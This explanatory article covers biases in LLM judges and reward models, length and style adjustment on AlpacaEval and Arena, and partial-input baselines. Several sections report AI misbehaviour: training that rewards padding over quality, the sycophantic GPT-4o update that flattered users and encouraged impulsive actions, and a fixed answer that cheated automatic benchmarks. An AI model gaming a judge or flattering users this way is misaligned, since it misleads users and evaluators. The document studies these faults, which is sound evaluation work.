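Judges seem to be swayed most by the order of the answers when they have trouble telling which is better. On JudgeBench, where the correct answer is objective and harder to identify, GPT-4o-mini reversed 38.0% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 12.7% on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 95.6% of JudgeBench correctly, reversed only 2.2%. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, more accurate judges tended to reverse fewer verdicts (correlation −0.957).

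The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, but this can make judges less accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered the accuracy of three models on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points.

### Cited authority and other labels

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added a favourable or unfavourable cue to each answer. Some cues were labels attached to an unchanged answer, such as a line attributing it to GPT-4 or GPT-2. For the cited-authority cue, a language model inserted a plausible academic reference into the text. Seven judges graded each version from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change in grade for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average grade without a cue was 5.84.

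| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Academic-style citation | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Attribution to a stronger or weaker model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Note on what most reviewers thought | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Note about how carefully the answer was revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| A few explanatory phrases (length) | +0.16 | −0.60 |

The favourable citation barely changed grades on average, but it raised them by 0.21 on biomedical questions and lowered them by 0.16 on social reasoning puzzles. A citation may also be relevant to the grade. If the judge is meant to measure factual accuracy, an invented reference is an error, and a judge that checked it should lower the grade.

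Unfavourable cues affected scores much more than favourable ones in every judge. Even GPT-4.1, the most resistant, took off 0.36 points on average for an unfavourable cue and added 0.02 for a favourable one. Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people. The asymmetry remained when they made the grading stricter or more lenient, so it does not arise simply because good answers were already near the top of the scale.

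The note about reviewers had the largest effect and is the hardest to classify. A report that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful is evidence about its quality that a reader might reasonably consider. It is irrelevant only if the judge is supposed to assess the answer independently. Either way, a report that 92% found the answer helpful should not have lowered the grade. The judge may have treated the note as an attempt at manipulation, but the experiment did not test this.

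### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

Testers cannot easily change who wrote a text while keeping the text the same, so they usually have several models grade one another's answers and check whether each scores its own especially high. *MM-JudgeBias* found this tendency in the average scores that judges gave to responses from three models. A model could also give its own answers a high average because they are good, so a convincing test needs an outside standard, such as human grades for the same responses.

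There are two main explanations for why judges favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing and found that the better they became at this, the more they favoured their own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, pointed to familiarity instead. Compared with human raters, judges gave higher grades to text that they found predictable, whether or not they had written it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge will also favour other models that write as it does, and hiding the author's name will not help.

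This bias can also affect the audits. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by keeping their judges separate from the models that wrote the edits, but Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write most of the altered answers and included GPT-4o among the judges.

### Agreement with the user

A tester can isolate the effect of agreement by adding the user's opinion to a question whose correct answer does not depend on it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also examined data used to train reward models and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed the user's mistake over a correct response.

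When the rater is also the user, the cause is fairly clear, because people tend to believe their own opinions and a response that shares them looks correct as well as pleasant. Evidence on current LLM judges is thinner, since none of the 2026 audits described here varied the user's opinion. The closest test is the note about reviewers, where a favourable consensus lowered grades, so judges may not defer to users in the same way as reward models.

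### The wording of the rules

An irrelevant feature can also be in the judge's instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. They kept the record the same and reworded the policy. All three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including scope and exceptions. To check the judges' sensitivity, Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

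The middle columns of the table give the share of verdicts that changed after an equivalent rewording, minus the share that changed when the judge ran again on the same policy.

| Judge | All equivalent rewordings | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy replaced by a lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
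| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Almost every verdict that changed under the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were following the policy's content. For every judge, the change of policy altered at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewordings did, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The smaller effect of rewording is still a problem, because if moving an exception clause changes 9% of verdicts, two benchmarks with the same rules could report noticeably different safety rates.

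They also report that 18% to 43% of changed verdicts were unreasonable, meaning that the case was clear and the rewording equivalent. This headline figure needs care because it is a share of changed verdicts, not of all verdicts, and includes changes that a plain rerun would have produced. For GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording the policy caused no more changes than rerunning it unchanged, but 31% of its changed verdicts still counted as unreasonable. This pulled its overall invariance score down to 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. The low score mostly reflects randomness, which is a problem of reliability, not specificity.

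The judges' ranking also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected under the first policy and the most affected under a second.

### What happens inside a biased judge

Xu and colleagues also examined three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, as they graded answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations for the same answer with and without a cue, then averaged the differences over many answers to get a typical direction for each kind of cue. These directions became more distinct in the later layers.

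They then intervened at a single layer by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × bias direction

With a positive α, the judge graded clean answers as if they carried the unfavourable cue. With a negative α, grades for answers that did carry the cue returned almost to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model in general does not explain the result.

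A further control suggests that different biases overlap. When Xu and colleagues used the direction for one cue to reproduce the effect of another, the effect was less than half as large as with the matching direction, but still about three to four times that of a random direction. The directions may therefore combine a general tendency to lower the grade with something specific to each cue. Xu and colleagues claim only that a direction is sufficient to change grades, not that cues normally change grades through it. They estimated the directions from cases where the grade moved by at least two points, which leaves out the many answers where the cue had little effect.

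A simple predictor based on the directions could identify which grades a cue would lower on three unseen benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A language model given only the text reached about 0.63.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a different fault, in which a judge's verdict depends on whether it must give a rating or a label. In the five open models they examined, both formats used a shared set of components in the middle and later layers, and then separate components turned the judgment into a number or a word. They attribute the inconsistency to these final components, and if they are right, it arises after the judge has assessed the answer. The cues that Xu and colleagues studied seem to affect the assessment earlier, because the best layer for intervening was sometimes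 as early as the seventh.

### What selecting on the score does

Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As before, let the score be X = C + N, where C comes from the construct and N from irrelevant features. Let C and N be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and leave random error aside. The expected value of C for a given score is then a straight line through zero, with slope Cov(C, X)/Var(X). Because C and N are independent, Cov(C, X) is just Var(C), which gives

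E[C | X = x] = x · Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(N))

If C and N have equal variances, half of any gain in the score is irrelevant. For example, if both variances are 1 and the developer chooses the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the winner's score will be about 3.55 on average, with 1.77 from real quality (C) and 1.77 from irrelevant features (N). Choosing on C alone would have raised real quality by 2.51. If Var(N) were only a quarter of Var(C), the winner's real quality would be 2.24.

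*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, because the selected answers are still better than average.

### Why training can do worse

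Selection picks from existing answers, whereas training changes the model so that it produces new ones. In training, the spread of N among ordinary answers therefore matters less than how easily training can increase N. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which in effect limits how far it can move, so training favours the changes that raise the score most for a given amount of movement.

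Suppose one unit of this budget can raise C by 0.1 or N by 0.5, and that each point of N lowers C by 0.2 because padding makes the useful part of an answer harder to find. Using ten units on C raises both quality and the score by 1. Using them on N instead raises N by 5 and lowers C by 1, so the score rises by 4 while quality falls. Training that optimizes only the score will therefore put the budget into N.

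Irrelevant features are often easier to produce than relevant ones. A model can write longer answers to every question more easily than it can become better at mathematics. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two other ways the link between a measure and its goal can fail. An intervention can change the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. Optimizing hard for the measure can also push a system into a range where the original relationship no longer holds. A feature can therefore cause problems in training even if it barely affects scores in an audit of ordinary answers, because few of those answers contain much of it.

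Answer length was the first well-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models against reward models in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. Language models judged that improvement, so a preference for length may have affected both the training and the evaluation. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned the association between length and preference from their training data.

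Later tests suggest the direction of this bias now varies. *One Bias After Another* found four reward models that did worse on verbose solutions, and training against them might well produce answers that are too short. A developer therefore can't assume that an old correction for length still adjusts scores in the right direction.

Agreement with the user caused a more public failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

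The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can also favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the terms used here, the new signal contained both C and N, since agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

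OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a limited test seemed to like it. The user test was weak evidence, because sycophancy can make users like a model more in a test, just as it can raise a reward based on their ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one.

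## How can length and style be removed from a preference score?

An evaluator can balance out the effect of answer order by swapping the two answers, but length and formatting come from the systems being compared. To remove their effect, the evaluator has to find comparisons where they happen to be equal, or estimate how much they change the score and subtract that amount.

### Swapping the order

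The easiest way to keep a judge's preference for the first answer from favoring one system is to toss a coin for each pair of answers to decide which one the judge sees first. Over many pairs, each system comes first about half the time, so neither gains overall. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts balances the order within each pair, not just on average, but it doubles the number of judgments.

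Both methods make the comparison fair, but they also shrink the measured gap between systems. Suppose one system would win 73.1% of the time if order had no effect, which is a log-odds of 1 (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). If coming first adds 1 to the log-odds and coming second subtracts 1, the system wins 88.1% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second, or 69.0% on average. The better system is still ahead, and two equally good systems would still get 50% each. But the stronger the judge's preference for one position, the closer every average moves to 50%.

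### Matching on length

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove the effect of length, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. The evaluator could instead compare two systems only on prompts where their answers are about equally long. Exact matches are rare, so a common compromise is stratification, which means grouping the prompts by the difference in answer length and giving each group a fixed weight.

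For example, suppose system A gives the longer answer on 80% of prompts and wins 70% of those, but only 40% of the prompts where its answer is shorter. Its raw win rate is 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 40% = 64%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 55%.

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried splitting the prompts by whether the system's answer was longer or shorter than the baseline's, then averaging the win rates of the two groups equally. This helped somewhat, but it gives too much weight to a small group. If a system's answers were longer on 98% of the prompts, the other 16 prompts would supply half its score.

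A developer could exploit this by cutting every answer to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The group of longer answers would then consist almost entirely of wins and still count for half the score. GPT-4's length-balanced win rate rose by 40.8 points when Dubois and colleagues shortened its answers in this way.

Matching answers by length also changes which prompts count. If two systems write equally long answers mainly to simple factual questions, a result on those prompts may not hold for essays. People who match answers while building a test set can also overcorrect, as happened with RewardBench, where the length bias was reversed.

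### Adjusting with a regression

Statistical adjustment keeps all the comparisons and estimates how much the unwanted feature contributes to winning. It usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and makes the chance that one system beats another depend on the difference between their strengths. The adjusted version adds a term for style:

P(i beats j) = σ(β_i − β_j + γ(z_i − z_j))

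Here z is a style feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ is the weight voters or judges give it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. With several features, each has its own z and γ.

Suppose β_i − β_j = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, and i's answers are one unit longer than j's. The raw win rate for i is σ(0.2 + 0.5) = σ(0.7), or 66.8%. Setting the length difference to zero gives an adjusted win rate of σ(0.2), or 55.0%. Length therefore accounts for about 12 of the 17 percentage points by which i's raw win rate exceeds 50%.

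The evaluator can estimate β and γ from the votes if the style gap between the two systems varies from prompt to prompt.

| Style gap (i minus j) | Log-odds that i wins | i's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.3 | 42.6% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| +1 | 0.7 | 66.8% |

Plotted against the gap, the log-odds form a straight line with slope γ. At a gap of zero, the log-odds equal the difference in strength. Logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes.

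### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers from the start but left length alone, because people also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit this preference to a degree that people would probably not have rewarded. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what each system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their formula is

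P(system beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(length gap / standard deviation of the gap) + ψ · difficulty)

where θ is the system's strength relative to the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so an answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly more credit than one two standard deviations longer. The last term allows for the fact that the baseline is harder to beat on some prompts than on others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the middle term and average the resulting probabilities over all the prompts.

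They estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the systems together, and then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each system. Adding a new system therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged. The adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two systems in a comparison turns 60% into 40%.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate as a percentage before and after the adjustment.

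| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

On the raw scores, GPT-4 Turbo prompted to be concise ranked below all three weaker models prompted to be detailed. After adjustment, it ranked above them whatever the instruction. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread across the three instructions, relative to the average score, fell from 25% to 10%. But for the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and its relative spread fell mainly because its scores rose. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something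 useful.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment raised the older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, by 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose five places, and several open models with long answers fell eight. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias, since they were likely to target AlpacaEval.

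Agreement with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena also improved, from a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this falls slightly short of the usual standard (p = 0.07). The comparison is also an imperfect test because the Arena votes were not adjusted for length, and a score with no length effect should disagree somewhat with a human ranking that has one. The better agreement probably means that the raw AlpacaEval score rewarded length more than people do.

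### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), now titled *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a similar adjustment for Chatbot Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length in tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

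With these features in the model, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

The new Arena ranking fitted many users' impressions, since Li and colleagues began by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. This is only weak support for the new ranking. AlpacaEval's designers could compare their adjusted ranking with human votes, but the Arena ranking already consists of human votes, so Li and colleagues had no outside ranking to check theirs against.

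A later test of the same method has the same limitation, but it shows how much the choice of features matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes users cast during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI adjusted for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, separately and then together. In the table, a model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, so ties are common.

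| Model | Rank without adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash could rank from third to tenth, depending on the adjustment. The result for o3 is easier to interpret. It often returned plain text where other models used Markdown, and users liked Markdown. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 up four places.

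Loading time is a stranger feature to adjust for, because users preferred the slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, or that some unmeasured feature may explain the pattern. If slower models give better answers because they reason for longer, adjusting for loading time would penalise them for the extra reasoning.

### What Arena adjusts for in 2026

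Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry model with additional features for style control but doesn't list them. The company, formerly LMArena, has published the code it uses to fit the model, so outsiders can try their own features on the votes it releases.

In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added terms to its text, vision, search and document rankings to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models. In the resulting votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model they had already been talking to.

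The search ranking is an exception to adjusting for style. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry model the default for search while it studied the difference.

At the top of the ranking, even a small uncorrected influence could change the order. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models using 9.2 million votes, with 26 points between first and tenth place. On the usual scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the tenth-placed model 53.7% of the time. A style feature left out of the statistical model could account for the whole gap by shifting fewer than four votes in a hundred.

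### What adjustment assumes

The method works only if style varies enough within each system. In the worked example, suppose i's answers were always one unit longer than j's. The votes would then give only the last row of the table, 66.8%. A difference in strength of 0.2 with γ = 0.5 would fit that figure, but so would 0.7 with γ = 0, or −0.3 with γ = 1. The adjusted win rate could therefore be 55.0%, 66.8% or 42.6%, and collecting more votes between the two systems could not show which is correct.

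Arena can avoid this problem by estimating one γ from all its models together, so that models with more varied answers supply the missing information. This requires assuming that voters respond to length the same way regardless of which model wrote the answer. AlpacaEval avoids that assumption by estimating the effect separately for each system, but its estimates depend more on variation within each system's answers.

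Because of this dependence, shortened answers can also distort the regression. If a model's bad answers are all very short, the regression can attribute their failure to length, and the adjustment then removes the failure from the score. With the shortened GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% by penalising large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only if necessary.

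The correction also depends on length affecting preference in the way the formula assumes. Scale AI's formula treats the gap between answers of 400 and 200 tokens as equal to the gap between answers of 4,000 and 3,800, because both are 200 tokens. Arena's original formula divided the difference by the combined length of the two answers, giving 0.33 for the first pair and 0.03 for the second. Arena's version seems closer to what a reader would notice, but neither formula can represent a preference for longer answers up to some point and shorter ones beyond it.

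Finally, the regression can remove only what someone has measured. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.2 difference in strength in the worked example comes from i's more cheerful tone. Without a term for tone, the regression counts that 0.15 as strength. The adjusted win rate stays at 55.0%, when it would be σ(0.05), or 51.2%, without the difference in tone. If cheerful answers also tend to be longer, the length term will absorb only part of the effect.

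When Arena later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to its style features, the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling for the original four features had therefore left some of the effect of tone in the scores.

Adding more features does not help when a feature accompanies real quality. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality, because votes on unedited answers cannot separate them.

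### A fixed answer that won

An unmeasured influence can raise a system's score even when the system doesn't answer the questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program in AlpacaEval that returned the same text for every prompt. The text, which they prepared without using the benchmark's prompts, had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Fixed answers also beat the best verified models on two other benchmarks with LLM judges, scoring 83.0 against 82.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

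The length adjustment further inflated the AlpacaEval result. The raw win rate was 76.9%, almost ten points below the adjusted rate, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer's short length. When an answer is shorter than the baseline's, the length term normally counts against it, so setting that term to zero raises its score. This is appropriate for a good model that writes briefly, but here it raised the score of a text that had won for a reason the regression did not measure.

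Zheng and colleagues first tried fixed answers that praised their own quality, and these won less than 1% of the time. The text that succeeded exploited a particular weakness of the judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and might fail against a current judge. A better length formula would not have stopped it, but anyone who read a few of the winning answers would have noticed that they were all the same.

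## Can a test be passed without the ability it names?

The fixed text that won on AlpacaEval could not have answered the questions, because Zheng and colleagues wrote it without seeing them. Testers can run a similar check, called a partial-input baseline, on most benchmarks. They withhold something the task should require, such as the question or an image, and measure how well a system still scores.

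*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) traces the method to two 2018 papers on natural language inference, by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A system that sees only the hypothesis should have to guess, but models did better than chance because the hypotheses contained clues to the labels. For example, if people who write contradictions often use the word "nobody", a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that word appears.

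Let F be a system's accuracy with the full input, B its accuracy with part of the input withheld, and g the accuracy of guessing. Then B − g is how far the system scores above guessing without the withheld part, and F − B is how much its accuracy rises when that part is restored.

### Multiple choice without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions held back from training.

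| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also withheld) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and has ten options per question instead of four. The trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, even though the extra options should have made the right answer harder to find. Chandak and colleagues attribute the higher score to the additional wrong options, which GPT-4 Turbo generated. In the original TruthfulQA, the right answer was often the odd one out among four options. The test's designers had cut the options to two to remove this clue, but the trained model still chose correctly 83% of the time.

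Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. So a low score from an untrained model doesn't show that a benchmark is free of clues, and the trained model's 41% doesn't show that a model taking the test for the first time would find them.

Stronger models do find some of them without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks without the questions, and all 12 scored well above guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

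To see how models did this, Balepur and colleagues classified 180 of the written reasoning traces that three models produced on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues. In one example, a model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. It chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The engine was correct, but the question was about exothermic reactions. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got it wrong.

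More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and some of the questions may have been in the training data, although none of the guesses matched an original word for word. Still, working out a missing science question and answering it takes some knowledge of science. GPT-5 scored 55.7% without seeing the questions, which is a serious fault in a reading test but a smaller one in a test of scientific knowledge.

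### An exam filtered against one model

The obvious repair is to delete the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukraine's appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the options, eight times per question in random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, where guessing would average less than one. Ovcharov deleted every question that Haiku got right at least five times, plus a few with too few usable replies, and kept 8,128.

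A score above 25% on the remaining questions does not by itself show that a model recognised the right answer. Option A is correct in 29.0% of them, so a model that always picks A scores 29.0% without reading anything. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's preference for certain positions would earn:

habit score = Σ (share of the model's picks at a position × share of right answers at that position)

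The table gives percentages for some of the 19 models. Ovcharov calculated the excess before rounding.

| Model | Score without the question | Habit score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

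Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, which explains nearly all of its apparent success. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered about half of the questions that Haiku's filter had passed as clean. The other models outside the table were all within about three points of their habit scores.

A second experiment confirmed the difference between habit and recognition by placing the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy at each position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the answer in the first position to 65.0% with it in the last, but its four accuracies added up to 142.7%. GPT-5.6's added up to 200.9%.

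A text search through 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation found the right option only 12.8% of the time, so the models were not simply picking out quotations from the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as a legal phrase without reading the question. That recognition is partly relevant if the exam is meant to test knowledge of legislation, but irrelevant if it is meant to test whether a candidate can apply the law to a question.

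Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the exam and its answers have been public since July 2024. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked for its exact wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. When answering without seeing the question, neither model did better on the items it could reproduce than on the others. But the 95% intervals for that comparison extended about 17 points or more in each direction, and the check did not include GPT-5.6, so memorisation may still have contributed.

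Other repairs have also backfired. Rewriting the wrong options in the Ukrainian exam lowered the score without the question to 16.8%, which is too low, because a right answer that consistently looks the least plausible is also a clue. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Models given its options in a prompt, without training, do worse than on the original, but a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

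Changing the format works better. Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another legal benchmark, whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. Chandak and colleagues remove the options altogether. The system writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On difficult maths problems, agreement with the true grades was 0.97 for this method and 0.26 for multiple choice, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. False positives made up 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice grades.

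### Questions about images, without the images

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six visual benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and the share was highest on medical benchmarks. *MIRAGE* suggests that the text alone is enough to answer most of the questions.

That conclusion is too strong, because some of the accuracy that remains comes from guessing. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, gives the figures needed to allow for this. Commercial models averaged 51.47% without the image, 21.27 points below their score with it, and guessing would earn 25.92%. They therefore kept 71% of their accuracy, but only 55% of their accuracy above guessing:

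(51.47 − 25.92) / (72.74 − 25.92) = 0.55

This is still a large leak. *VMMU* attributes it to ordinary exam technique, such as eliminating options or using knowledge of the subject, and its analysis found no sign that the models had seen the questions before.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared three models with and without images. Without images, scores on three tasks barely changed, while scores on others fell by up to 60 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the image on a multiple-choice volume task with a fixed layout. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covered ten subject areas, and the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across them. At least one of its five models was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions, but that figure is harder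 to interpret because five models will produce more lucky guesses than one.

The same paper proposes that models answer even when there is no image because their training data always include one, so they never learn what to do without it. A model may imagine the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question and answer as if it had seen it. Because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, the imagined image will often contain a noteworthy finding. In medicine, this would favour a diagnosis over a normal result.

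*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers, before releasing a test, train a model on the text of some of its questions and check it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a spatial reasoning test with questions built from templates, this raised Qwen2-7B's score without images by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a test of university subjects, such training helped the model little, even though GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Training exposes patterns peculiar to a test, but a strong model without this training can use general knowledge that a small one lacks, so designers need to both train a model on the test's text and try a strong model on the questions without images.

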